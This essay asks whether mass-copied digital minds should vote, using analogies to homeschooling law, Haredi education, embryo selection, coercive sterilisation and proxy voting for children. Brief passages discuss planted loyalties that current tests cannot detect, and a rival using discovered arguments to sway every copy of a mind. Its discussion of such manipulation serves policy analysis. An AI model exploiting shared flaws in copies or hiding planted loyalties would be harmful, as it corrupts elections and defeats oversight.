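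A designer could reduce the risk of losing every vote at once by copying ten successful minds 100,000 times each. If each of the ten groups had an independent 10 percent chance of defecting, the typical error would fall from 300,000 votes to about 95,000. The groups would have to fail for different reasons, but minds built from the same original model might share flaws that predate the designer's training.

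For everyone else, shared flaws are a reason for more concern. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be much wiser than its members if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose that 1,001 voters each have a 55 percent chance of picking the better of two policies. The majority will pick it more than 99.9 percent of the time if they judge independently, but only 55 percent of the time if they are copies that always agree, however many copies there are. Human voters are far from independent too, because they share newspapers, prejudices and party leaders. But they don't all make the same mistakes, so one group may notice a danger that another overlooks.

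A mistake in a digital mind's values could therefore thwart its designer's aims and still do great harm. Suppose a party made a million copies of a mind that seemed moderate, but they turned out to share the sympathy for political violence that appeared in Graham and colleagues' left-trained model. The party would not get the voters it wanted, and the electorate would gain a million extremists. A rival who discovered which instructions or arguments changed one copy's mind could also use them on all the others and take over the party's bloc.

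## Open upbringing and whether a designed mind could have one

Few parents could keep the rest of the world away from a child for eighteen years. She will learn something from a teacher, a cousin or a phone that they would rather she hadn't. A company that trains a digital mind, however, can choose everything the mind reads before it votes. Many people would say this is the real difference between raising a voter and manufacturing one. But democracies let some parents shut out much of the world, and still let their children vote when they grow up.

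### What parents can't control

Nearly every democracy requires parents to have their children educated, but some give parents far more freedom than others. Germany requires children to attend school. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from the Konrads, a Christian couple who wanted to teach their children at home. It accepted the German courts' argument that society has an interest in preventing "parallel societies". In Texas, parents who never enrol a child in a public school can teach her at home without telling the authorities.

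Friends, television and the internet reach most children without help from the law. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, adds a right to information from a variety of sources and a right to be heard in decisions that affect the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that most countries have ratified the convention, but the United States has not. At eighteen the child may legally move out and change her religion.

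None of this guarantees an open upbringing. A family can live among people who agree with it, pick a school that teaches its doctrines and buy a phone that blocks most of the internet. American constitutional law protects much of that.

### Oregon's private schools and Wisconsin's Amish

In 1922 Oregon's voters approved a law requiring most children between eight and sixteen to attend public schools. Hostility to Catholics and immigrants drove much of the campaign. A military academy and a Catholic order that ran schools and orphanages sued. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925) because it unreasonably interfered with parents' liberty to direct their children's education. The justices held that a state has no general power "to standardize its children" by forcing them to learn from public teachers only.

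The justices also assumed that a state may inspect every school, make all children attend one, and require "certain studies plainly essential to good citizenship". Parents can therefore choose who teaches their children, but the state can require some subjects the parents might leave out.

*Pierce* also shows that state control of schooling is different from an open upbringing. Oregon's law would have mixed Catholic children with everyone else, which might have made their upbringing more open, but it would also have put one institution in charge of nearly every child's schooling. A government that controlled the lessons of a whole generation could shape far more voters than any parent could.

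Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, who belonged to Amish churches, kept their fourteen- and fifteen-year-old children at home after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father $5. The fathers believed high school would endanger their children's salvation. John Hostetler, a scholar of the Amish, testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Amish community in the United States.

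In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Wisconsin argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that citizens need education to take part in politics, and that children who later left the Amish would need it to make a living. The majority accepted both aims but doubted that one or two more years of school would serve them. The Amish had supported themselves and obeyed the law for more than two centuries, and the majority thought this was strong evidence that they could meet the duties of citizenship. It found no specific evidence of how many people left the Amish.

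Byron White joined the majority but called the question close. He wrote that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and that the state could legitimately try to give them that option. He found eight years of schooling narrowly sufficient, but said it would have been a very different case if the Amish had refused all schooling.

William O. Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the three children for their views. Frieda Yoder had testified that she herself opposed high school on religious grounds, so Douglas agreed that her father should win. Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy had not testified, and he wanted new hearings to find out what they thought. He wrote that the decision put at risk "the future of the student, not the future of the parents." Wisconsin had only 256 school-age Amish children according to a 1968 survey, so asking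 them all would not have been hard. Douglas also cited a 30 percent rate of children leaving one Pennsylvania church and reports of rates up to 50 percent elsewhere, though far fewer leave the Amish today.

The opinions contain hardly anything about the children's votes, although citizenship was half of Wisconsin's case. The closest they come is a footnote on Thomas Jefferson, who was reluctant to force instruction on a child against the parent's will. He proposed instead that nobody should become a citizen of the state without being able to read. Parents would still have been free to deny their children an education, and the children would have been denied citizenship as a result. Congress banned literacy tests nationwide in the 1970s, after southern states had abused them for decades. Since then, a state that wants better-educated voters has had to improve education rather than exclude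 people who can't read.

### A right held in trust

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg turned Douglas's worry into a theory. Adults have rights that a small child can't yet use, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg argued that the child holds these rights "in trust", and that other people can violate them in advance. A two-month-old can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate her right to do so later. Feinberg called these rights together the child's right to an open future. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, treats *Yoder* as the test case for this right.

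Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, distinguishes three readings of how open a child's future has to be. The strong reading requires adults to preserve, as far as feasible, every option that the grown child could permissibly choose. The moderate reading requires a reasonable range of skills and options. The weak reading protects only the child's developing capacity to make choices.

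Millum thinks Feinberg's argument needs the strong reading and fails to support it. Cutting off a baby's legs is already an assault on the baby, so the example doesn't show that rights-in-trust exist. And respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If a man refused to lend his pen yesterday and will refuse again tomorrow, but agrees today, a friend may borrow it today. A child who can't yet decide has no decision to respect. The moderate reading is more plausible, but someone then has to say which options matter, and the right itself doesn't specify them. In a later paper, *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that a child's interests and other familiar rights can account for whatever is worth keeping in the idea of a right to an open future.

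This criticism succeeds against anyone who hopes to derive a school curriculum from the phrase "open future", but it matters less for voting. The weak reading of Feinberg's right looks too modest to settle arguments about human upbringing, because nearly every child, Amish or not, develops the capacity to weigh reasons and choose. Parents would have to do something terrible to prevent it. But a designer might leave that capacity out of a digital mind, or include it for everything except politics. The weak reading would therefore rule out some of the most worrying digital voters.

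### The case for parents

Defenders of parental and religious liberty object to the starting point. Public Discourse (2016) describes the philosopher Melissa Moschella's argument against the liberal positions of Amy Gutmann, who puts making good citizens first, and James Dwyer, who puts the child's autonomy first. Both positions give the state final authority over the purpose of education. Moschella holds that this authority belongs to parents and comes from their relationship with the child rather than from the government. *Political Parenthood* (Strauss, 2025) presents the opposite view, that parenthood is a political office that the law creates and limits for the child's sake.

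A more modest defence, which doesn't depend on where authority comes from, is that no upbringing is neutral. A child who grows up Amish loses some chance of becoming a physicist, and one who spends her adolescence in a competitive high school loses some chance of becoming a contented Amish farmer. If Hostetler was right, compulsory high school might have closed the Amish way of life to everybody. Some liberals go much further in the other direction. Matthew Clayton argues that parents themselves should stay neutral between religions and other general views of life, a position that *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (Hohl, 2025) contrasts with common sense. Few families could manage that, and I doubt many children would be grateful for the attempt.

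*Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* traces the split among liberals over *Yoder* to a disagreement about whether a way of life has value only if a person chooses it on reflection. Those who think so tend to favour the state's schools, while those who think a life can be good without such reflection tend to favour the parents.

The political theorist William Galston takes the second side, with one firm condition. In a lecture, Galston (2004) described individuals, parents, religious bodies and the state as separate sources of authority, none of which should take over the others. A group need not be liberal internally, but according to a review of his book *Liberal Pluralism*, it must give its members an effective right to leave, not merely a formal one. Galston wrote that this requires members to know that other ways of life exist, be able to assess them, be free of the mind control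 some cults practise, and be fit to live elsewhere.

Those conditions demand a good deal, and many real upbringings fall short of them.

### Schools without mathematics

Haredi boys in Israel often study little except religious texts after the age of about thirteen. A 2008 law lets their secondary schools leave out the national core curriculum, which includes mathematics, English and science, and still receive part of their state funding. Israel's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the law in 2014. The State Comptroller reported in 2020 that about 84 percent of Haredi boys of secondary-school age were not learning the core subjects. (Haredi girls usually learn more of them, since many will have to support a family while their husbands study.)

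After the 2013 election, a coalition without the Haredi parties tried to change this by tightening the funding rules for younger boys' schools, but a coalition that depended on those parties undid the reform in 2016. The graduates of these schools vote, and the parties they elect protect the schools. If an electorate waits too long to open an upbringing it disapproves of, it can therefore lose the power to do so.

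New York has also tightened its oversight of private schools and then relaxed it. State law has long required these schools to provide an education "substantially equivalent" to that of public schools. In 2015 a group of former students, parents and teachers complained that 39 yeshivas (Jewish religious schools) in New York City did not meet this standard. At one of the largest Hasidic boys' schools, more than a thousand pupils took the state tests in reading and mathematics in 2019, and every one failed. The state issued new regulations in 2022, and the next year the city found that 18 yeshivas fell short. In 2025 the state's highest court upheld the regulations, but the legislature had already given schools easier ways to comply and put off full enforcement into the 2030s.

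The latest dispute is about money. A federal tax-credit programme due to start in 2027 will fund scholarships that can pay for private schools in states that choose to take part. Zimmerman's *Teachers unions to Hochul on federal school choice tax credit* (2026) reported in September that teachers' unions and civil rights groups had urged Governor Kathy Hochul to stay out. The Jewish Star's *Hochul joins yeshiva-aiding federal program* (2026) reported in October that she was going ahead. The state's education department has also proposed rules that would shut many yeshiva graduates out of state aid for college tuition, according to The Yeshiva World's *CHUTZPAH* (2026), a hostile account from November. If it is right about the effect, the rules would hurt graduates who want more education and had little say in how much they received as children.

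All these students can vote at eighteen. Federal law lets an American citizen who can't read bring someone to help her in the voting booth, such as a parent or a rabbi, but not her employer or a representative of her union. The law thus restricts who can help her vote, but her right to vote doesn't depend on whether anyone steered her thinking throughout her childhood.

An open upbringing can't be what entitles people to vote, then, or some yeshiva graduates would have no vote. But it could help explain why democracies tolerate differential fertility. Most children meet people who disagree with their parents, and the state can intervene for the rest, though it seldom does. When democracies do act against a closed upbringing, they put pressure on parents and schools. If that is the right model, a law on digital minds should set conditions for designers, and a mind whose designer broke those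 conditions would keep whatever claim to a vote it had.

The model works less well when one designer is responsible for everyone. Thousands of Haredi couples bring up their children separately. They quarrel, move house, follow different rabbis and sometimes raise a child who leaves, whereas a single company could give a million minds exactly the same closed upbringing.

### Programming a person before birth

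In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing a child's genes to give her a talent or a temperament. Parents who teach a child also shape her without her consent, but they do it by talking to her. She can answer back as she grows up, and she can later reexamine what they taught her and reject some of it. She cannot respond in this way to a genetic choice her parents made alone before she was born, and can only live with it or resent it. Habermas feared that such a person might not see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can safely assume the child would agree.

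Habermas makes upbringing sound more like a conversation than it often is. A three-year-old can't discuss her first language or her fear of hell, and some adults never get free of either. Genes also don't fully determine what a person does, so a woman whose parents chose her genes for musical talent can become a plumber. The contrast between upbringing and genetic design is still useful, even if it is one of degree, because it concerns whether the person can examine the influence and reject it.

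Training a digital mind falls partly on each side of Habermas's line. Much of it uses text, as teaching does, and models sometimes behave better when that text gives reasons. But training adjusts the model's weights whether or not the reasons are good, and the mind has no chance to disagree before the adjustment takes effect. A designer could argue with a finished mind, but would also have quicker ways to change its views.

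The American philosopher Michael Sandel thought Habermas had misidentified what is wrong with designing children. No child chooses her own genes, whether or not someone else chooses them. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), Sandel objected to what designing does to the parents. He thought having a child should teach people to accept someone whose traits they didn't choose, an attitude for which he borrowed the theologian William May's phrase "openness to the unbidden". In his view, parents who choose a child's traits want mastery. He saw the same fault in parents who push a child through years of tutoring and sports training.

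Sandel's objection to refusing the unbidden clearly applies to a designer who makes ten minds, rejects the nine that vote the wrong way and copies the tenth. But his objection concerns the designer's attitude, and elections also need protection from people with good attitudes. Someone could cherish whatever mind turned up and make a million copies of it out of affection.

### Choosing among embryos

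Parents can choose among several possible children, though they can't yet design one. During in vitro fertilisation, a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body and grows the embryos for about five days. It can then remove a few cells from each embryo and have a laboratory read the DNA. A company adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait, and the parents decide which embryo to implant. American companies such as Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight have sold this screening, mainly for disease risk. In 2025 Nucleus and Herasight also offered predictions of height and intelligence. Nucleus charged about $6,000, and Herasight as much as $50,000.

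None of them advertised a score for politics. But political outlook is partly genetic, so such a score is conceivable. Suppose one could explain 5 percent of the variation between people on a scale from left to right, and a couple with average politics chose the most right-wing of ten embryos. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Brothers and sisters differ genetically by only about half the variance found in the whole population, so the expected shift in the child's politics is

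1.54 × √(0.05 / 2) ≈ 0.24 standard deviations

If the country is evenly divided, the child's chance of ending up on the right rises from 50 percent to about 60. A party that persuaded 100,000 such couples to do this would gain about 10,000 supporters. At $20,000 a couple for the fertility treatment alone, each additional supporter would cost $200,000 and be unable to vote for eighteen years.

This is an absurd way to win elections, but it is a good test of the two philosophers' views. Nobody has edited the child's genes, and she might have been conceived naturally. Habermas opposed selection as well as programming, because selection makes a child's existence depend on whether she meets someone's specification. Yet she can go to an ordinary school, argue with her parents and vote for whoever she likes. A Haredi boy had no designer, but he may reach eighteen without having met anyone who disagrees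 with his teachers about God. If the problem were choices made before birth, she would be more troubling than he is. I think most people who worry about elections would worry more about him, or rather about a system that produced many like him.

Philosophers have also objected to genetic selection on the basis of Feinberg's right, and *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child’s Right to an Open Future* describes considerable disagreement about whether and how selection threatens that right. Any complaint on the child's behalf is difficult because, without selection, her parents would probably have had a different child instead of her. A digital mind would be in the same position, because a different design would have produced a different mind. Other voters can still complain, because their share of power shrinks whichever mind the designer makes.

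Embryo selection gives parents a little of Diana's power to choose a person for how that person will act. It is harmless because parents choose from about ten embryos, can predict behavior only weakly, have one child as a result, and can't control who else will influence that child.

### No default and no inner conflict

Shulman and Bostrom themselves raise Habermas's and Sandel's worry. They ask whether there is something wrong with precisely engineering a digital mind's preferences so that it will consent to what its makers want, and they note that many people would object to doing this to a human embryo. They offer two reasons why digital minds might be different.

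Parents who decline to design a child leave matters to ordinary conception, but programmers may have no such default. They have to train the mind on some objective and give it some preferences. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, since programmers must choose, it seems reasonable to choose whatever has better consequences.

This is a fair answer to anyone who blames designers for making choices at all. It also leaves Feinberg's theory without a baseline. He wanted education to help a child find the life that "best fits his native endowment", and a digital mind's endowment is whatever its designer put there. A designer who built a mind to love tax cuts could plausibly say that supporting them came naturally to it.

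But having to choose something doesn't excuse every choice. A trustee has to invest the money somewhere, but she still may not put it in her own failing business. Defenders of religious parents also say that no upbringing is neutral, but they don't conclude that parents may do as they like. A designer could choose a mind's politics by lottery, draw them from the spread of opinion in the population, or give that part of the training to someone with no stake in the result. The designer could also make one copy of the mind rather than a million, or make none, which is the default.

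Their second reason is the mind's own welfare. A person whose parents had engineered her to respect them might still have other inclinations. She might feel terribly guilty about disappointing them, or part of her might stay frustrated all her life. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind might avoid this if its designers made it more unified, or added respect for humans with a "light touch" that didn't interfere with its other business.

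Freedom from inner conflict would be a real improvement for the mind but could be bad for an election. People who leave a closed community usually begin with a conflict, such as a doubt they can't get rid of or a friendship their elders forbid. Inner conflict is painful, but it is also one of the ways people discover that they were taught something false. A perfectly unified mind would be happy, but it might have no reason to reconsider its loyalties, and then no rival could ever win its vote.

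The mind's approval wouldn't settle much either. Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing an AI to have specific motivations is not generally wrong, and that AIs able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it. But they also warn that consent is an unreliable safeguard when a designer has engineered it, and that nobody should create a mind likely to be miserable even if it would approve. The same caution applies to politics, because if a designer built a mind to endorse its own values, its endorsement is evidence only that the design worked.

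So both replies work better as defences of designing minds than of letting those minds vote. Shulman and Bostrom were concerned with more than elections, but one of their proposals would make engineered preferences central to politics.

### A friendly supermajority

In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds," Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom look for a settlement between humans and digital minds, which could become far more numerous than humans and might get much more well-being from the same resources. They compare three ways to divide the world's resources: all to humans, all to digital minds, or 99.99 percent to digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. They argue that digital minds would make the economy so rich that the third division might be at least 90 percent as good for humans as the first, and it would be almost as good for digital minds as the second.

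The settlement would be hard to sustain, because once humans are a small minority, the majority could vote to take the remaining 0.01 percent. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating "a supermajority of high-welfare digital minds" that want to keep the settlement and will uphold it when they design the next generation of minds. They compare this protection for humans to the care societies already give to minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

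The argument for seeing this as a safeguard is that somebody will shape the digital majority anyway. Bostrom and Shulman point out that without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run would override the values of existing electorates. If humans are going to be outnumbered, they would be foolish to leave the majority's goodwill to chance. Human parents also try to raise children who will respect old people's pensions.

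Humans may not need a supermajority to protect their existing rights, however. Suppose a country has 240 million human voters and 2.4 billion digital ones, and changing the constitution takes two-thirds of the votes. Just over a third, or 880 million, can block a change. If all the humans vote together, they need just over 640 million digital allies, about 27 percent of the digital electorate. Humans could then keep any right already in the constitution, and the other digital minds could hold other opinions. Designers who insist on a supermajority also get the power to pass new laws.

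It then matters a great deal what the minds are built to uphold. Shulman and Bostrom write of upholding human "rights and privileges", and mention property. Humans agree fairly widely that nobody should kill or enslave them, but they disagree about who should own what. Billions of voters built to preserve property rights would settle that disagreement in favour of the people who own most today. A party could describe nearly its whole programme as protecting humanity. Whoever was designing minds at the time would be packing the electorate.

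Shulman and Bostrom recommend asking whether people would accept the same treatment of humans. Suppose South Africa's apartheid government had found a drug that made every black child grow up content with white ownership of the land, and had then introduced equal votes. Hardly anyone would call the result democratic. Defenders of the supermajority can answer that those children already had a claim to the land, whereas the digital minds would not exist without the arrangement. They can also answer that the digital minds would receive nearly everything under it. I find the second answer stronger because the privilege is so small compared with what the majority gets, but it helps only while that remains true.

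Making the minds build the same loyalty into their successors is harder to defend. Bostrom and Shulman advise against early, permanent choices, particularly ones that could remove the will to reverse them. Creating a supermajority that reproduces its own convictions looks very much like such a choice. If the settlement proved unjust to some group nobody had thought of, almost no one would be left who wanted to change it.

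There may be a way to protect human rights without packing the electorate. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement. Such an AI could guard a list of human rights as a constitutional court does, without needing a vote. They note that copied minds could enforce a tyranny as faithfully as minority rights, so this approach would have its own danger. But people could read and debate the list before giving it to the AI.

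### What openness would take

A legislature that wanted to require openness of digital minds would first have to decide who trains them. A mind trained by only one company would resemble a child who had never met anyone but her parents. Having the government do the training would repeat Oregon's mistake on a larger scale. Several parties with different politics could each supply part of the training, though the last to train the mind might undo the work of the others.

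They would also have to trust one another not to cheat. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for treaty bots. Two rivals could build one together so that both understand it, but this fails if either can insert a flaw that the other can't detect. Or the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side inspect it, if the less skilled side is able to build one. Digital voters would raise the same problem among more parties, and tests for planted loyalties are not yet good enough to solve it.

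Mixed training might also produce a million minds with the same moderate views. Human voters differ because they grow up in different families, so it might be better to have different parties train different minds and make sure that each mind later meets the others' arguments.

Experience after training is therefore just as important. To have an open upbringing, a mind would need to work for people other than its designer, read what it liked, and talk to minds and humans with other views without the designer listening in. Galston's conditions for being free to leave a group also apply well to a designed mind. It should know that other political positions exist and be able to assess them. It should be safe from direct tampering with its opinions, and it should be able to pay for its own hardware or have a right to it. If its designer can switch it off for changing its politics, it is much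 less free to leave than a Haredi teenager is.

A designed mind also has to be able to change its values in response to what it learns, which depends partly on its design and partly on the law. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that, to protect a mind against manipulation, earlier saved versions of it might inspect later changes and veto the bad ones. That is sensible for changes someone else imposes, but for the mind's own changes of view it would be like letting an eight-year-old veto the opinions of the eighteen-year-old she becomes. A designer could save a loyal early version and use it to veto every later doubt. The law would need to protect a mind's own revisions from its earlier versions as well as from its maker.

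An open upbringing limits a designer only if nobody selects minds for their politics afterward. If a company were allowed to copy only the minds that came out supporting its party, every copy would remember an open upbringing and would have reached its opinions as honestly as anyone, but the company would still have chosen the result.

One remedy would be to require that minds be copied before their upbringing, so that each copy would need its own teachers, work and acquaintances before it could vote. A million copies would probably still end up more alike than a million human children. But the designer could no longer predict how they would vote, and would have to pay for each upbringing separately, as parents always have.

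A mind that can revise its values enough to stop supporting a party could also stop respecting human life, which is what a friendly supermajority is supposed to prevent. The law on schools suggests a compromise, since *Pierce* lets a state require lessons essential to citizenship and leaves most of the rest to others. Designers could likewise fix a few commitments, such as not killing people and accepting election results, and let the mind form its own views on taxes, borders and religion. Human voters would have to agree on these commitments before designed minds could vote.

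## Reproductive liberty, rough equality and the child's own vote

People may tolerate large families without ever having thought about how slowly births add voters, how unpredictably children vote when they grow up, or the role of open schools. They may believe that stopping births would be worse than living with the results, or that no couple can add enough voters to matter. They may trust parents' motives, or think that the vote belongs to the child and so the parents have gained nothing objectionable.

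### What preventing births involves

A government that wants fewer births quickly may resort to coercion, as India's did in the 1970s. After Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, her son Sanjay, who held no government office, campaigned for mass sterilisation. The central government set targets for the states, which passed them down to local officials, police and schoolteachers, some of whom lost pay if they brought in too few people. Some states required sterilisation certificates for loans, licences or housing. In November 1976 police surrounded Uttawar, a largely Muslim village in Haryana, and took men away for vasectomies.

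The Shah Commission, an official inquiry set up after the emergency, found that doctors had sterilised about 2.6 million people in the year to March 1976 and 8.1 million in the following year, against a target of 4.3 million. Nobody knows how many of the 10.7 million agreed freely. The commission recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. In the election of March 1977, Gandhi's party won none of the 139 seats in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. Sterilisations fell below a million in the year after the election.

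A government with this power can also choose whose children will never vote. In India the pressure fell hardest on the poor, on lower castes and in many places on Muslims. The U.S. Supreme Court had recognised this danger in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), when it struck down a law for sterilising repeat offenders. Justice William O. Douglas warned that in the wrong hands the power to sterilise could make groups "inimical to the dominant group" disappear. Controlling births to protect elections would therefore give the government far more influence over the future electorate than any family has.

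This is a very good reason not to prevent births, but governments can limit their political effect in other ways. India's seat freeze did so without touching anyone's body. A government could also let couples have as many children as they liked but give each child from a large family less than a full vote. Most people would find that outrageous even though it involves no surgery, so horror at coercion can't be the whole explanation.

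Enforcing a limit on copying digital minds would involve searching computers, not surgery. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to monitor any computer capable of running such minds, including private ones. They suggest a digital inspector that reports whether it has found a crime and then discards its memories of the search. This is much less intrusive than what happened in Uttawar, though a government that could search every computer might be tempted to look for more than illegal copies. The limit would also have to stop copies before they ran, because removing them afterwards could amount to killing them.

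### How much one person can add

Pregnancy, childcare and money keep each person's contribution to the electorate small. The U.S. Department of Agriculture estimated that middle-income married parents would spend $233,610 raising a child born in 2015 to age eighteen. Rich people can overcome some of these limits, but only to a degree. In 2014 Thai police investigated a wealthy 24-year-old Japanese man who had fathered at least sixteen children through surrogates. The founder of a clinic he had used told reporters that the man wanted 10 to 15 babies a year and had talked about using his big family to win elections. In 2018 a Thai court gave him custody of thirteen of the children.

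A man who fathered fifteen children a year for thirty years would have 450. They could take over a village like Bloomingburg if they all lived there and voted as he wished, but their votes would rarely decide a national election.

"Rough equality" is a slightly misleading description of people's ability to create voters by having children, because many people can't have any, and democracies don't give them extra votes to make up for it. The low limit on how many children one person can have matters more, because it prevents anyone from adding thousands of voters alone. A group can still grow through births, as the Haredim have in Israel, but that growth depends on decisions by a great many couples.

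Copying would remove the limit on how many voters one person can create. Suppose it costs $10,000 to run a copy until the next election. The median American household had about $193,000 in 2022, counting its home and savings, so it could pay for 19 copies if it spent everything. Someone with a billion dollars could pay for 100,000. If cheaper hardware cut the price to $100, the household could afford 1,930 copies and the billionaire ten million, so the ratio would still be about 5,000 to one. Money also helps people have children, but no billionaire has 5,000 times as many as an ordinary family.

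A law could restore a limit by letting each citizen create, say, two digital voters in a lifetime. This would stop the billionaire from creating thousands in his own name, but it wouldn't keep humans in the majority. If 240 million citizens each created two, there would be 480 million digital voters, two-thirds of the electorate, and they could all arrive in the same year. A company might also pay people with no interest in digital offspring to apply on its behalf, much as the Bloomingburg developers paid for names on the register.

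### Children for the nation

Most parents don't have children to win elections, but political and religious leaders have sometimes asked them to. The best-known example comes from Quebec.

New France had about 70,000 French-speaking settlers when Britain conquered it in 1760. By 1871 Canada had more than a million people of French origin, although hardly anyone had arrived from France in the meantime. In 1918 the Jesuit priest Louis Lalande popularised the phrase *la revanche des berceaux*, or "the revenge of the cradle", for the idea that the French would recover through large families what they had lost in war.

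People of French origin made up about 31 percent of Canada's population in 1871 and 30 percent in 1961. Immigration to the rest of Canada and the departure of about 900,000 French Canadians for the United States kept their share from growing. Quebec's fertility then fell from almost four children per woman in the late 1950s to under 1.4 in 1987. The next year the province began paying parents for each new baby, and by 1992 it paid $8,000 for a third child.

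Probably few couples had babies for the sake of French Canada. Priests taught that contraception was a sin, farms needed workers, and the birth rate was already falling when Lalande wrote. But even if a couple did have their tenth child for the nation, English Canadians who feared the French vote did not propose to give that child less than a full vote. In 1912 Ontario, where many French-speaking families were settling, instead restricted teaching in French to the first two years of school. The rule was meant to influence what the children would become, and the province gave up enforcing it in 1927. When Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, told Turks in Europe in 2017 to have five children instead of three, no European government tried to identify the children born as a result.

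A parent's motive for having a child matters more to the child than to the election. A mother who wants a child for the child's sake has a reason to stop at the number she can look after, and she will probably go on loving a son who votes against her party. Bostrom and Shulman point out that companies and states may create digital minds without this sympathy, and want regulation to ensure that the minds have good lives. Creators who lack sympathy would also find it easier to scrap a mind for its politics.

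Mass copying could do harm even if the motive were innocent. An accounting firm might make ten million copies of its best bookkeeper to prepare tax returns, with no political aim. If the copies can vote, and they all dislike a plan to simplify the tax code, they may defeat it as surely as if a lobby had created them to oppose it. A law against creating minds *in order to* sway an election wouldn't apply to this firm. It would also fail to catch most of those who did intend to sway an election, since almost any company could give a business reason for its copies.

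### The child's own vote

The parents of six children still have one vote each. The other six votes will belong to the children, who will work, pay taxes and live under the law for decades. Everyone else's share of power shrinks a little when the children grow up, but nobody had a right to a fixed share.

This explains why it would be outrageous to discount the votes of people from large families. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy in a world of copied human minds, one participant proposed a similar discount, under which anyone who made a copy, "electronic or flesh", would divide their voting power with it. Total voting power would never change, and politics would shift only when people changed their minds.

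If the rule applied to ordinary families, an only child and her parents would share two votes, or 0.67 each. A couple and their six children would also share two votes, or 0.25 each. A woman with five siblings would have three-eighths of an only child's vote, although she had no say in how many siblings she had.

If creating voters through birth is acceptable because the vote is the child's own, people should be much less comfortable with a system in which parents cast their children's votes. Reformers have been proposing such a system for more than 150 years.

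### Parents voting for their children

The system is often called Demeny voting, after the demographer Paul Demeny, who suggested it in 1986 as a response to low birth rates. *Family Voting as a Solution to Low Fertility* (Jäger, 2018) traces the idea back to France, where in 1850 the poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine looked forward to a day when a father would have as many votes as there were old people, women and children in his home. French legislators debated family voting in the 1870s and again in 1923. The Vichy regime's 1943 draft constitution would have given a double vote to parents of three or more children, but it never took effect. From 1893 to 1919, Belgium did give one extra vote to married men and widowed fathers who were at least 35 and paid a household tax, but the number of children made no difference, and husbands without children also qualified.

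Those plans mostly rewarded the head of a family. Modern supporters say the vote is the child's and the parent merely casts it. *Give Parents the Vote*, by the law professors Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), makes the fullest case. Children are 23 percent of American citizens. Parents who live with children under eighteen are only a quarter of adults, but parents and children together are 42 percent of the population. Under the proposal, a single parent would cast one extra vote for each child, and two parents would each cast half of that vote. Any state could adopt this for its own elections and for Congress, though it would not gain seats.

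Kleinfeld and Sachs argue that apportionment already gives children's influence to the adults who live near them. They think parents would use it better than strangers, because parents know and care more about their own children. They also think politicians neglect people who can't vote. Their example is American schools that stayed closed during the pandemic after bars had reopened.

The argument is persuasive about children's interests, but less so about whose vote the parent is casting. Kleinfeld and Sachs hold that parents may decide what their child's interests are, even against the child's wishes. A father could then cast his daughter's vote the same way as his own and still call it hers. Stephanopoulos (2025), in *Give Young Adults the Vote*, objects that American parents are on average considerably more conservative than their children, so the proxy votes would often go against what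 the children want.

Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that parents already make medical decisions for children who disagree with them. But a court can overrule parents who refuse a child a blood transfusion, while the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking a proxy vote. They consider this difference minor, but it seems more serious, since a parent's power can be called a trust largely because it is supervised.

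Kleinfeld and Sachs's *What Is Voting For?* describes what their critics would do instead. Stephanopoulos would give young adults' votes more weight according to how many children live nearby. In an average district, each vote cast by someone aged 18 to 29 would count 1.7 times. Joseph Fishkin would lower the voting age to fourteen and do nothing more for younger children. Only Fishkin's plan would let any children cast ballots themselves.

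### Why no country has adopted it

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has twice considered giving children the vote from birth. A cross-party group proposed it in 2003, with parents as proxies. A second group tried again in 2008 and added that young people could register to vote themselves once they felt able to judge. Clear majorities rejected both motions, according to Mehr Demokratie (2025), an association that campaigns for more direct democracy.

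Party advantage doesn't seem to explain the defeats. The political scientist Eckhard Jesse, in *Stellungnahme zum Antrag „Mehr Demokratie wagen durch ein Wahlrecht von Geburt an“*, told a Bundestag committee that disputes over voting rules are usually about power, but that neither side in this one sought party gains. Pau (2009), speaking for the Left party in *Zu Protokoll gegebene Reden*, opened sceptically but asked readers not to dismiss the second motion at once, because it had a rational core.

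The constitution was a serious obstacle. It sets the voting age at eighteen, and changing that takes a two-thirds majority in both houses. It also protects certain principles, including democracy, from any amendment. *Fragen zum Wahlrecht von Geburt an* (2017), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), sets out the dispute over whether proxy votes would violate these principles. Supporters say that parents would hold each child's vote in trust, so every citizen would still have one vote. Opponents call this disguised plural voting, because parents would cast extra ballots and the number of people voting would not increase.

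Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, considered giving mothers extra votes while it was writing a new constitution in 2011. The American law professor Tom Ginsburg objected that this would undermine the rights of people who choose not to have families. Kleinfeld and Sachs, who quote him, answer that childless people have no right to win elections merely because children don't count. The plan never became law, and the constitution adopted that April gave the vote to adult citizens.

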